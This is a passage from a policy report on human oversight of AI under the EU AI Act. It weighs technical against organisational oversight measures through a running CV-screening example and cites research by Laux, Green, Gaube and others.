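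These observations only loosely support the familiarity explanation. Prégent and Grinbaum give no counts, and their examples are more about the issues people raised first than the measures they chose. Some groups also reached agreement after comparing their reasons, which suggests a person's first proposal may not be a settled preference.

Another possible explanation is that people propose what they can control. The seller of a CV-screening tool can add an override button, but it cannot decide how many recruiters its customers employ. This explanation fits NIT less well, because NIT is both developing and trying out its tool and so could change its own working arrangements.

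The tool's early stage may matter more. NIT is using it only in preliminary studies, alongside an independent manual analysis. At this stage, developers may find it easier to specify a feature than to say how much staff time oversight will need. Bayerl and colleagues advise teams working on early-stage systems to mark their measures as preliminary and review them later.

### Why proposing a measure is not judging it effective

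The templates contained no instruction to rank measures or choose between them, so even an accurate count would not show which measures the participants thought worked best. A participant who believed that extra staff would prevent more errors could still propose a stop button because it was cheap, a standard required it, or it seemed wrong to leave it out.

The number of measures also depends on how people divide them up. The engineers' entry for human review combines a sign-off procedure, warnings about uncertain outputs, different levels of access, and the removal of bulk approval. If the engineers had listed these separately, their one measure would have counted as four without any change in their views.

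Teams had to say how someone could check each measure, but many of these checks show only that the measure is in place. For human review, the engineers suggested using audit trails to confirm that a person had validated every safety-critical report. Those records would show full validation even if the reviewers had missed every error. The planted errors are an exception, because the engineers proposed recording how many of them users detected.

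The engineers had already used planted errors to audit their tool. Under time pressure, engineers approved suggestions in batches and missed all the high-priority errors. One error that experts missed would have put a car into reverse while it was parking forwards. Up to 45% of the tool's suggestions were correct but useless, which gave reviewers more to read and made the dangerous ones harder to spot. The appendix does not say how many people took part, so the audit is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they happen.

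In response, the team proposed removing batch approval and requiring a written comment whenever an engineer gave a suggestion any rating other than "Correct and Useful". Removing batch approval makes careless approval slower. The comment requirement could backfire, because an engineer in a hurry might accept a doubtful suggestion just to avoid writing the comment. Sterz and colleagues had the same worry about override reports.

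After the audit, the team could equally have proposed an organisational measure, such as giving engineers more time for each analysis. It knew that time pressure was part of the problem, and it expected resistance to its own proposal at companies that wanted rapid software releases. Its choice of an interface change therefore does not show that it compared the two remedies and found the technical one better.

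Researchers could find out what people prefer by asking them how they would spend a limited budget. For example, they could ask a retail chain's managers and recruiters whether they would rather spend a fixed sum on a better display for the CV tool or on more time to review applications. The answers would show which option they prefer, but not which one catches more errors.

### A later list from the same project

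AIOLIA's training framework includes a later portfolio of measures, and its oversight section differs greatly from the original count. Of the 18 measures Prégent and Grinbaum list there, 6 are technical, 8 are organisational and 4 are both. The technical ones include letting people pause, override or reverse automated decisions, and using AI to assist with oversight when people can no longer keep up. The organisational ones include a policy on which sensitive decisions must involve human judgement.

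The slight lean towards organisational measures is no better established than the earlier lean towards technical ones. Five of the eight organisational measures concern content restrictions or moderation of what users say, which has little to do with checking a hiring or medical recommendation. The group that deals directly with human control has two technical measures and three organisational ones. A separate group on over-reliance and deskilling has four of each.

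The portfolio is also not independent evidence, because it grew out of the same use cases. Its developers then revised it through internal reviews and pilot training sessions. It does show how easily the count can change, because two lists from the same project put much the same measure in different categories. The portfolio labels active human review of a system's outputs as organisational, while the safety engineers' list labels human review of safety-critical outputs as technical.

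### Interviews with companies and civil society

Evidence from outside AIOLIA is even less informative about the choice between technical and organisational measures. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, studied attitudes to the AI Act through 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 stakeholders. Participants included providers, deployers and civil society organisations. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the work, and the German AI Association supported it.

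Hacker and colleagues describe human oversight as a recurring concern in their interviews, but their published list of interview themes has no category for it, and they quote only one interviewee on the subject. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the company Tiplu, said that human oversight was the only "really new" element in the AI Act, because heavily regulated industries such as health care and finance already have extensive risk management. The quote does not show whether she would rather meet the new requirement with software or with staff.

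The interviewees said more about the deployer's duties in Article 26. One AI provider said that customers had become less willing to buy and that it had to calm their fears, especially about their duty to ensure that their data suited the system. A representative of a large industrial company with more than 4,000 software applications expected an "insane administrative effort" if nearly all of them came to include AI.

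These complaints do not establish that stakeholders oppose organisational measures, even though some of those duties are organisational. The quoted remarks concern data, instructions and the large number of systems, and neither speaker objects to training overseers or giving them authority. Hacker and colleagues suggest clarifying or reconsidering monitoring duties that duplicate liability law, but do not propose dropping the duty to assign competent overseers.

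Another interviewee, from the forklift maker Jungheinrich, said that providers cannot give deployers all the information they need because providers do not know how each deployer will use the system. If so, deployers have to provide some oversight measures themselves. But these could still be technical, such as an approval step the deployer adds to the software.

The civil society organisations mostly prioritised tighter rules on biometric identification, more transparency and meaningful assessments of the effects on fundamental rights. Someone could support all of these and still favour either technical or organisational oversight measures.

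Neither the AIOLIA lists nor these interviews are based on a representative sample. Hacker and colleagues chose participants to cover a broad range of views, and AIOLIA relied largely on its own partners and their contacts. Prégent and Grinbaum cite a survey by Evans and Maris, but it concerned professionals' confidence in applying AI ethics and the training they wanted. None of this work can show what share of providers, deployers or overseers prefers technical or organisational oversight.

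## The arguments for putting technical or organisational measures first

Putting one kind of measure first means deciding which should get time and money first and which the law should require most firmly, while still using both. Supporters of technical measures argue that these measures reach more widely, that the provider knows the system, that the effects of training fade, and that safety engineers have for decades used a ranking that favours technical measures. Supporters of organisational measures argue that an overseer may have every feature on the screen and still be unable to use it.

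### One design for every customer

A provider that improves its product improves it for every customer at once. If the seller of the CV tool adds a warning about foreign diplomas, the retail chain gets it, and so does a small hotel with one part-time recruiter. With training, each customer would have to learn of the problem, cover it in a course and repeat the course whenever someone new joined.

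The law strengthens this argument. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act prescribes in some detail what providers must design, but puts only minimal obligations on deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. "Minimal" slightly understates the duty in Article 26(2), but that duty is vague, so a provider that wants to be sure a measure exists has good reason to build it into the system.

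A flaw in a technical measure also affects every company that uses the tool. A confidence score that looks more reliable than it is will mislead recruiters at all of them, whereas a bad training course misleads only the people who attend it. A single design may suit some customers better than others. A pop-up that helps the hotel's recruiter with ten applications a week could become a nuisance at the chain, where recruiters see hundreds a day.

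### The provider's knowledge

The provider usually knows most about how the system fails. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that their technical documentation must also cover accuracy for specific groups of people and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The retail chain, by contrast, cannot easily tell a systematic weakness in the tool from a run of weak applicants if it receives only thirty foreign diplomas a year.

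But the provider can pass on its knowledge without building anything, by writing in the instructions that the tool reads foreign diplomas badly. The chain can then teach that to its recruiters. A warning on the screen, however, appears while the recruiter is looking at such a diploma. The argument therefore holds if people use what they see at that moment more reliably than what they learned months ago.

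Providers' motives are a bigger difficulty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's wording may give providers a reason to design for too many overrides rather than too few, for instance by telling overseers that an output may be unreliable. The provider, which knows the system best, then looks diligent about automation bias, while the deployer has to deal with the false overrides and the people affected may lose a correct decision.

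The provider's knowledge can also go out of date. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, points out that AI systems often change while in use, as developers retrain them on new data or user feedback. Warnings based on earlier tests may then not cover new weaknesses.

### How training wears off

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes how trained overseers lose the practice that keeps them competent when AI takes over their work. A recruiter who has read only the tool's shortlists for three years may have become worse at judging an application unaided, and a yearly course on the tool's limits would not restore that skill. The software, however, still shows its warnings as it did in the first week.

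Even recent training may teach the wrong skill. Judges have plenty of training in their own field, but the researcher Johannes Walter, quoted by Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, knew of little research on how to help them judge AI advice better.

However, a warning that never changes can lose its effect if people learn to click past it. The World Economic Forum's point is also a problem for technical measures. A display can show the recruiter that a score is uncertain, but the recruiter still has to judge whether the applicant is good. If that ability is fading, the remedy is probably regular practice without the tool, which an employer has to organise. The decay of training is therefore a reason to prefer measures that require little skill from the overseer, but many technical measures require a lot.

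### The ranking of safety controls

Safety engineering offers a more general argument. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ranks five ways of protecting workers from a hazard by their general effectiveness. In the case of the CV tool, the hazard is a wrong score, and most of the levels have a rough counterpart:

1. Elimination removes the hazard. The chain stops scoring applicants.
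2. Substitution replaces it with something safer. The chain uses a simple check for a required licence.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people. The software withholds a score when it cannot read a diploma.
4. Administrative controls change how people work. The chain trains its recruiters and limits their caseloads.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a hard hat, comes last. It has no obvious counterpart in hiring.

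NIOSH prefers the top three levels because they work "without significant human interaction". The bottom two need continual effort from workers and their supervisors.

Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets a similar order. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) compares the draft version of these steps to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, which puts safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. For example, if a language model produces toxic text, the provider can train it further, then filter its outputs, then inform users.

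Article 9(5) ranks only measures that a provider can take, so its placing of design first and training last does not settle whether technical measures should come first overall. Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that can reasonably be reduced through the system's design and development or through technical information. Schuett notes that the Act specifies no such risk-reduction measures for when the system is in use. The ranking also omits organisational factors such as a recruiter's caseload and authority.

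Article 14(2) weakens the argument further because it directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after Article 9 and the other requirements have been applied. The ranking therefore supports making the tool more accurate before relying on a recruiter to catch its errors. It does not support choosing a stop button over a lighter caseload to deal with the remaining errors, because both measures depend on what the recruiter does.

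### Where warnings and stop buttons rank

A confidence score, a warning or a stop button has no effect until a person reacts to it. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, accordingly lists alarms, labels and "computer messages" as administrative controls, alongside training and procedures. It lists machine guards and interlocks, which keep a machine from running in an unsafe state, as engineering controls.

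The training company OSHAcademy reports in *Recognizing and Controlling Hazards* that ANSI, the US standards body, puts warnings in a separate category above administrative controls. OSHAcademy disagrees, because a warning does not prevent exposure to the hazard.

In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop supervising it. Nobody could have responded usefully in 0.2 seconds, so a much earlier alert might have helped. But even an early alert works only if the operator takes it in and brakes.

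Hospitals use a version of the ranking that covers more mental work. The US Department of Veterans Affairs modelled it on the NIOSH hierarchy in 2001, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a patient safety organisation, reproduces it in *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*. The less a remedy relies on people remembering to do a task correctly, the stronger its rating. In an example about a patient who slid off a shower chair, IHI's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) grades a chair with secure straps as a stronger action, extra staff as intermediate and retraining the nurses as weaker.

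Sorting the hospital examples by kind puts technical and organisational measures at every level:

| Strength | Technical | Organisational |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that fit only the correct device | Leaders who get involved and balance staffing and workload |
| Intermediate | Computer alerts for dangerous drug combinations | Extra staff at busy times; simulation training with refreshers; two nurses who calculate a dose independently |
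| Weaker | Audible alarms and caution labels | Ordinary training; new policies; one person checking another's calculation |

The hospital ranking places extra staff level with computer alerts and above alarms. Leaders' involvement counts as a stronger action even though it depends entirely on people, perhaps because leaders can change everyone else's working conditions. The ranking therefore supports the measures that rely least on memory, whether technical or organisational. Its grades are expert judgements, and nobody has shown that they apply to checking AI outputs.

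Evidence from hospitals still gives some support for putting technical measures first. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* followed 148 corrective actions after 67 safety events at one academic medical centre. The researchers graded 56.8% of the actions as weak and only 10.1% as strong. Staff completed 97.6% of the weak actions and 80.6% of the intermediate ones. If employers tend to choose whatever is easiest, it may be safer for providers to build protection into the system. But the weak grade includes warnings as well as training, so a provider in a hurry could also choose a weak measure.

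### Technical measures that rely less on the overseer

Some technical measures work like an interlock. The CV tool could leave an unrecognised diploma unscored, or hold back a day's rejections if the rejection rate suddenly doubles. It could also send uncertain cases to a recruiter and process the rest automatically. Laux describes a similar arrangement in content moderation, where software selects a small fraction of posts for human review because there are too many for people to read.

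Sending only some cases to recruiters can help even if they get no better at spotting errors. In the earlier example, recruiters checked all 1,000 recommendations but noticed only 40% of the errors and acted on half of those. They corrected 9 errors and introduced 19 new ones.

Now suppose the tool sends them only the 200 recommendations it is least sure of, and that these include 30 of the 50 errors. With the same habits, the recruiters correct 5.4 errors on average and add 3.4, a net gain of 2. They correct fewer errors than before but also add far fewer, because they see 170 correct recommendations instead of 950. They also have more time for each case, and errors make up 15% of what they see instead of 5%, which should make errors easier to notice.

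Much of that gain comes from giving poor overseers fewer cases to review. For recruiters who notice 80% of the errors and act on all of them, the net gain would rise only from 17 to about 18, which is hardly worth the effort. Uncertain cases are also likely to be harder, and if the rate of false overrides rose from 2% to about 3.2%, the gain of 2 would disappear. Another 20 errors never reach a recruiter because the tool was confident about them.

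The GDPR may also be an obstacle, because Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions such as consent. If the tool rejects any of the other 800 applicants without a person looking at their cases, the chain may need to rely on one of those exceptions.

Automatic blocking may mean that a person is no longer overseeing the system. Laux compares "hard automation" in aviation, where the flight system can override the pilot, with "soft automation", where the pilot can override the system. Airbus chose hard automation and Boeing chose soft. Hard automation is difficult to reconcile with the overseer's power to override under Article 14(4), although Laux thinks it could be compatible with the Act for some steps. Blocking the CV tool's output is less of a problem for human oversight than blocking the recruiter's decision, because the recruiter can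 still decide the case.

The technical measures with the strongest case for a high rank are therefore those that require the least from the overseer, and some of them belong more to Article 9 than to Article 14. These measures may matter most for AI agents, which carry out long series of steps by themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents in practice. If so, control of agents may have to rely heavily on automatic limits.

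### The unused stop button

The main argument for putting organisational measures first is that a stop button prevents harm only if someone presses it. That depends on whether they have the time, the authority and some protection from reprisals, which come largely from their employer.

Suppose the retail chain expects recruiters to process 60 applications an hour, and an override takes five minutes to enter and justify. A recruiter who overrides four times an hour spends 20 minutes doing so and misses the target by a third, so using the override button makes the recruiter look slow even though the button works perfectly.

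The argument also has a legal version. For a fully automated system, the user's oversight might consist only of pressing a stop button. Laux comments that if this satisfied Article 14, human oversight would be "a very thin requirement". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present.

In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that systems penalise the person who overrides them. McClune also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune attributes their use of AI to the volume of work, but offers no evidence for this. If this explanation is right, a better grading screen would not have solved the problem.

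Supporters of technical measures can reply that a recruiter with ample time, full authority and a sympathetic manager corrects nothing if the screen gives no sign of what the tool got wrong. The unused stop button shows that organisational measures are necessary, but not that they should come first. Organisational measures deserve priority where overseers already notice errors and let them pass. Software can also partly make up for a lack of time. If an override took one click and had immediate effect, the recruiter would spend seconds on it instead of minutes, provided that managers did not insist on a written justification.

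### What the deployer knows and controls

The provider of the CV tool does not know that the chain's recruiters screen applications between shifts on the shop floor, or that half the applicants in one city trained abroad. This kind of local knowledge also matters in workplace safety. OSHA's *Identify Control Options*, a test version of its worksheet, tells employers to find out whether a proposed control would make the job harder and whether anyone would use it. It adds that workers often know the most about hazards because they are closest to them.

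Laux and Ruschemeier develop this argument further by asking who controls the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the design of the system and its interface, and the content of the instructions. The deployer controls many of the other causes that psychologists have identified, including workload, training, the working environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Yet Article 14 gives only the provider an explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will respond with a simple notice.

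They suggest reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers would also have to enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. A deployer could, for example, test how susceptible people are to bias before choosing them as overseers. It could also lighten overseers' workload, which may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. It is less clear whether the law requires measures like this, because Article 14(4)(b) mentions only awareness.

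A longer list of causes on the deployer's side does not show that those causes matter more. One misleading default on the screen might do more damage than tiredness and deadlines together, and Laux and Ruschemeier do not estimate the size of any effect. Local knowledge also helps only if the person overseeing the tool has some understanding of it. The hotel's recruiter may know the applicants well but not understand how the ranking works.

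### Incentives and institutionalised distrust

An overseer who notices an error may keep quiet to avoid the personal consequences of speaking up. Laux treats this as a problem of institutional design and borrows a solution from democratic theory. Elections, courts and juries are designed on the assumption that people in power may fail or abuse their position, and this distrust gives citizens better reason to trust the system as a whole. Laux proposes designing oversight in the same way, assuming that some overseers will be incompetent, tired or badly motivated.

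The proposal covers people who shape a decision before it takes effect, such as the recruiter, and people who review it afterwards, such as an auditor. The table applies the proposal's six principles to the CV tool and gives the effects Laux expects.

| Principle | Possible use with the CV tool | Effect on overseers' competence | Effect on their incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | The chain tests whether its recruiters catch errors | Positive | Positive |
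| Periodical mandates | The chain changes its outside auditor every few years | Negative, but uncertain | Positive |
| Collective decisions | A panel of three decides disputed rejections | Positive, but uncertain | Positive |
| Limited powers | A second auditor can challenge the first | Positive, but uncertain | Positive |
| Accountability | Rejected applicants can appeal | Positive | Positive |
| Transparency | The chain publishes how well its recruiters perform | Positive | Positive |

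The doubts mostly concern competence. Changing auditors makes it harder for a client to win them over with the prospect of repeat business, but each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch. Groups can pool their members' knowledge, but they can also amplify their members' errors, as the majority votes did in the cancer-cell experiment that Epping and colleagues analysed. Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgements. If so, the Act's two-person check for biometric identification makes more sense as a safeguard against one person's bad motives.

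These effects are predictions from theory. Laux developed the principles mainly for public bodies, so they may work differently in a company that can dismiss a difficult overseer. The principle of justification partly makes up for these limits. Following a proposal by Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies, Laux favours experiments to test whether overseers can do the job, and wants standards that make organisations disclose how well they perform. Such tests would not necessarily favour organisational measures, since the chain might find that a clearer screen helps its recruiters more than a panel does.

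### Paper policies, turnover and cost

An employer can quickly write an oversight policy without changing how anyone works. Laux warns that deployers have an incentive to make humans appear involved, since people tend to trust an AI system more if they believe a person is in the loop. A provider can also add a token feature, but an inspector can at least check whether a stop button exists.

Organisational measures also vary from one employer to the next. Laux expected the law to leave developers and users wide discretion over how to organise oversight. Employers may find little help in using it well. In *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a bachelor's thesis that reviews the literature, Jauhiainen (2025) found considerably less research on how deployers should carry out oversight than on the role of developers. The retail chain may have a personnel department that can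 work out a sensible arrangement, but the hotel probably does not.

When employees leave, they take their training with them. McClune describes companies that let experienced staff go to pay for AI, then brought them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that had replaced them. Documentation and handovers can preserve some of what such people know about a tool's failures, but probably not the practised judgement that makes their overrides useful.

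Many separate employers also have to pay for organisational measures, and most of them know less about AI than the provider does. Suppose a provider needs 1,000 hours to build a feature that sends uncertain cases to a recruiter. If its 300 customers each have two recruiters who each need four hours of training a year, the training takes 2,400 hours every year. NIOSH makes a similar comparison for physical hazards, noting that engineering controls can cost more at the start but tend to cost less to run, especially when they protect many workers.

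The comparison somewhat overstates the feature's advantage, because customers will probably pay for it through the product's price and recruiters still spend time on the cases it sends them.

The lower total cost also does not determine who should pay. One reason to make the provider responsible is that it created the risk and earns money from selling the tool. But the deployer chose to use the tool on its applicants and saves wages by doing so. If oversight were only a product feature, the deployer could keep those savings while the provider carried the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier want each party's duties to match its influence over the causes of automation bias, which would leave both with substantial work. Laux would give developers a larger share when a system keeps changing in use and oversight by the user would otherwise be largely ineffective.

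### The factual questions behind the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about fairness, but much of it turns on questions that researchers could answer:

- Do overseers mostly fail to notice errors, or do they notice them and let them pass? Better displays can help people notice errors, whereas authority and protection help them act on what they notice. More time may help with both.
- How often is an AI system uncertain when it is wrong? Sending doubtful cases to a person works well only if the system's doubts and its errors usually coincide.
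- Does a warning keep its effect for longer than a training course does? If people soon learn to click past it, technical measures lose much of their claim to durability.
- How much do workplaces differ? A provider can design once for errors and pressures that recur everywhere, but it cannot plan for conditions that only one employer knows about.
- When employers give overseers more time, authority or reason to speak up, do they correct more errors, or do they just override more often?
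- What do deployers do when the law leaves the choice to them? If most of them cut caseloads and protect people who object, the discretion is useful. If most write a policy and change nothing, even a mediocre built-in feature may protect applicants better.

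## The views that neither kind works alone and that neither can be relied on

Many researchers doubt that technical and organisational measures can be separated, and some doubt that either kind works well enough to rely on. The arguments for putting one kind first depend on both doubts being wrong.

### Oversight as a joint result

In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers spent a week discussing human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre. In their report on the seminar, Langer and colleagues take a sociotechnical view, on which a technology and the people and organisation around it produce results together. They say that oversight depends on technical design, on human factors such as motivation and workload, and on the context, including time, resources and clear roles. One working group added that training, design and organisational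 conditions make good oversight possible but are not oversight in themselves. On that account, a better display and a training course each only help the recruiter to monitor and intervene, so they are not competing alternatives.

Gaube and colleagues developed the seminar's ideas into a framework. In it, monitoring depends on whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer can notice it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. Intervention depends on whether the overseer can act and whether a workable action exists. The same failure can have technical or organisational causes. For example, an overseer may miss a warning because the interface hides it or because nobody taught them to look for it.

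One example is an AI system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100%. The system first transcribes the answers, so poor sound can lower an applicant's score, especially if English is not the applicant's first language. A monitoring tool warns the hiring manager about bad audio and transcription errors. The warning helps the applicant only if the manager has the skill and time to assess the interview independently. Without the warning, even a skilled manager would have to check every recording to find the scores distorted by bad transcription.

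### What the frameworks recommend

Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight, because some problems appear only when someone looks across many cases. In the hiring example, the work divides as follows.

| Layer | Overseer | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
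| Systemic | Technician | Performance and fairness figures for groups of applicants | Warn the other overseers or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Decide whether they are fairness issues, stop the scoring and suggest solutions |

Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for planning and documenting oversight. For each layer of oversight, an organisation describes the task, the technology, the people and the working arrangements. It then sets out how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

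Langer and colleagues describe similar needs for overseeing software that matches applicants to jobs. Overseers need dashboards that combine individual and aggregate data, reliable alerts, and clarity about their authority. The organisation also has to keep revising these arrangements as new problems arise.

This advice is useful, but it has not been shown to reduce errors. Small groups of the people who wrote the framework filled in the templates, and they did not measure whether overseers caught more mistakes as a result. The hiring template also shows that an organisation can document a problem without solving it. It lists the large number of applicants and the limited time for oversight as a risk, and it makes the hiring manager responsible for finishing quickly, but it sets no maximum caseload or minimum review time.

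### Choosing what to improve first

Measures can depend on each other without being equally urgent, because the weakest step in correcting errors has the most room to improve.

Suppose the retail chain's recruiters notice 80% of the CV tool's errors but act on only 10% of the errors they notice, because managers reprimand people who override it. Even a perfect display could raise corrections by only a quarter. If managers changed their attitude and recruiters acted on half of what they noticed, corrections would rise fivefold. An organisational measure should clearly come first there, though it would achieve nothing if the recruiters noticed no errors. At a company where recruiters act on every error they notice but notice only 10%, a better display might deserve priority, or better training if the display already shows what they need.

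A limited budget forces this kind of choice. The small hotel with one part-time recruiter cannot pay for both a technician and a compliance officer, and advice to attend to everything does not help it decide where to start. The framework does allow users to set priorities. Gaube and colleagues tell users of the template to focus on the layers that most reduce risk in their own context, which amounts to a local ranking.

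The sociotechnical view is therefore a stronger argument against a single ranking for all workplaces than against any ranking at all. Even a general ranking could be right on average, if the same step were the weakest in most deployments. Lawmakers and standards writers need such averages because one rule has to cover many employers. A single employer can instead look for its own weak step, for example by planting errors and asking recruiters which ones they noticed but let pass.

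### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that improving the weak steps would be enough. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. They take three approaches, and Green finds each of them inadequate:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. An agency can escape such a rule by having someone nominally approve each decision.
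- Fourteen stress that a person has discretion to depart from the algorithm. Green concludes from the research available at the time that people are bad at judging when to do so.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input, which broadly means that people can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. These demands resemble the abilities listed in Article 14(4) of the AI Act.

Green's objections to "meaningful" input apply to both technical and organisational measures. In most high-stakes settings, people can already override the algorithm, but they often use that power badly. Explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green does expect better design to help somewhat, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

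Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one.

Requiring oversight that does not work can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to sentence defendants with the help of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether they will be arrested again, provided that the judges kept their discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias but relied on judges to deal with them. It also upheld the sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it without the program. Green sees a contradiction in allowing the program but not letting it change the sentence, because a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

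The requirement can also shift blame onto front-line staff. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the chief of police blamed the investigators. The investigation was poor, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they decided to put such a system into use.

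Green would still object to some systems even if their overseers were perfect. Correcting every false match would make police facial recognition more accurate, but would not answer the objection that it expands surveillance. By making the system look safer, good oversight could even make it harder to argue that the police should not use the technology.

### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes making institutions justify an algorithm in two stages before they adopt it, rather than having governments simply remove human oversight.

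In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the answer depends on how much the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
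| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can oversee it. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find problems and possible remedies, followed by laboratory tests with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would have to keep monitoring how people use it after adoption. Everyone should assume that the oversight does not work until there is evidence that it does.

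In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The proposal favours neither technical nor organisational measures. An agency could test a new display against a lighter caseload and adopt whichever helped, or reject the algorithm if neither did. Such tests cost money, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with "resource-intensive empirical evaluations". The hotel could not run its own experiment. The provider of the CV tool could run one for all its customers, but could not easily reproduce each customer's deadlines and managers.

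The demand for evidence would work for private employers as well as government agencies. Democratic approval is harder to apply to private companies, since a business such as a retail chain has no elected council to vote on its software.

Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. This excludes the technician who monitors thousands of interview scores for unfair patterns. Someone could accept Green's whole argument about individual decisions and still want the systemic layer that Gaube and colleagues recommend.

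### Giving people tasks they can do

Melanie Fink, a legal scholar at Leiden University, is less sceptical in a 2026 commentary on Article 14. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), which summarises the commentary and a related podcast, Fink organises the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. In this report's terms, understanding depends on both the interface and training, while authority and environment depend heavily on the employer.

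Fink studies public authorities, where civil servants may be formally accountable for a decision but lack the time or understanding to influence it. Fink describes this as setting the human up for failure. The remedy is to decide the person's role in advance and give them tasks that people do well. People are not good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can give those affected a hearing. Fink distinguishes roles that concern the output, the process and accountability.

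At the retail chain, a recruiter might then spend less time re-scoring applications and more time talking to rejected applicants who object. An applicant could explain that a two-year gap was parental leave, information the CV tool did not have. Such conversations can reveal errors that the recruiter would not have found on the screen. But they help only applicants who come forward. Green makes the same criticism of rights to human review after a decision, because many people lack the knowledge or means to use them.

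### The last safeguard, and the alternative to it

One reply to the sceptics is that the law does not require people to catch everything, since Article 14(2) directs oversight "in particular" at the risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. Langer and colleagues similarly report that one working group saw human oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation. If better data and testing cut the CV tool's errors from 50 per 1,000 recommendations to 10, recruiters who notice nothing leave 10 errors uncorrected instead of 50.

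This reply answers the charge that the Act relies on overseers alone. It defends oversight itself less well, because the errors that remain after testing are likely to be rare and hard to spot. The words "in particular" also mean that oversight is not limited to leftover risks. The law may rely on people more than the idea of a last layer suggests. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, describes keeping a human in the loop as the "primary safeguard" against the risks of automation in the GDPR, the EU's Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Fink warns that human presence should not become an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

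Another reply is that critics should compare overseers with no human check at all, rather than with an ideal. A recruiter who catches a fifth of the errors is better than nobody, provided that false overrides don't cancel out the benefit. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, makes a similar concession in calling oversight a necessary safeguard, but it finds problematic assumptions about human judgement in the AI Act's version.

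Whether "no human check" is the right comparison depends on what would happen without the oversight requirement. In the earlier example, the CV tool alone made 50 errors, and recruiters corrected 9 but added 19, so the oversight failed by that comparison because it raised the total to 60. The chain is still better off than before it bought the software if its recruiters would have made 100 errors without the tool, but it should not have bought it if they would have made only 40.

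Green argues that a promise of human oversight can lend systems legitimacy and so persuade institutions to adopt ones they would otherwise reject. In those cases, the fair comparison is between using the system with oversight and not using it. If an institution would use the system anyway, the relevant comparison is with using it without oversight, and even weak oversight is worth keeping as long as it does more good than harm.

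### AI agents

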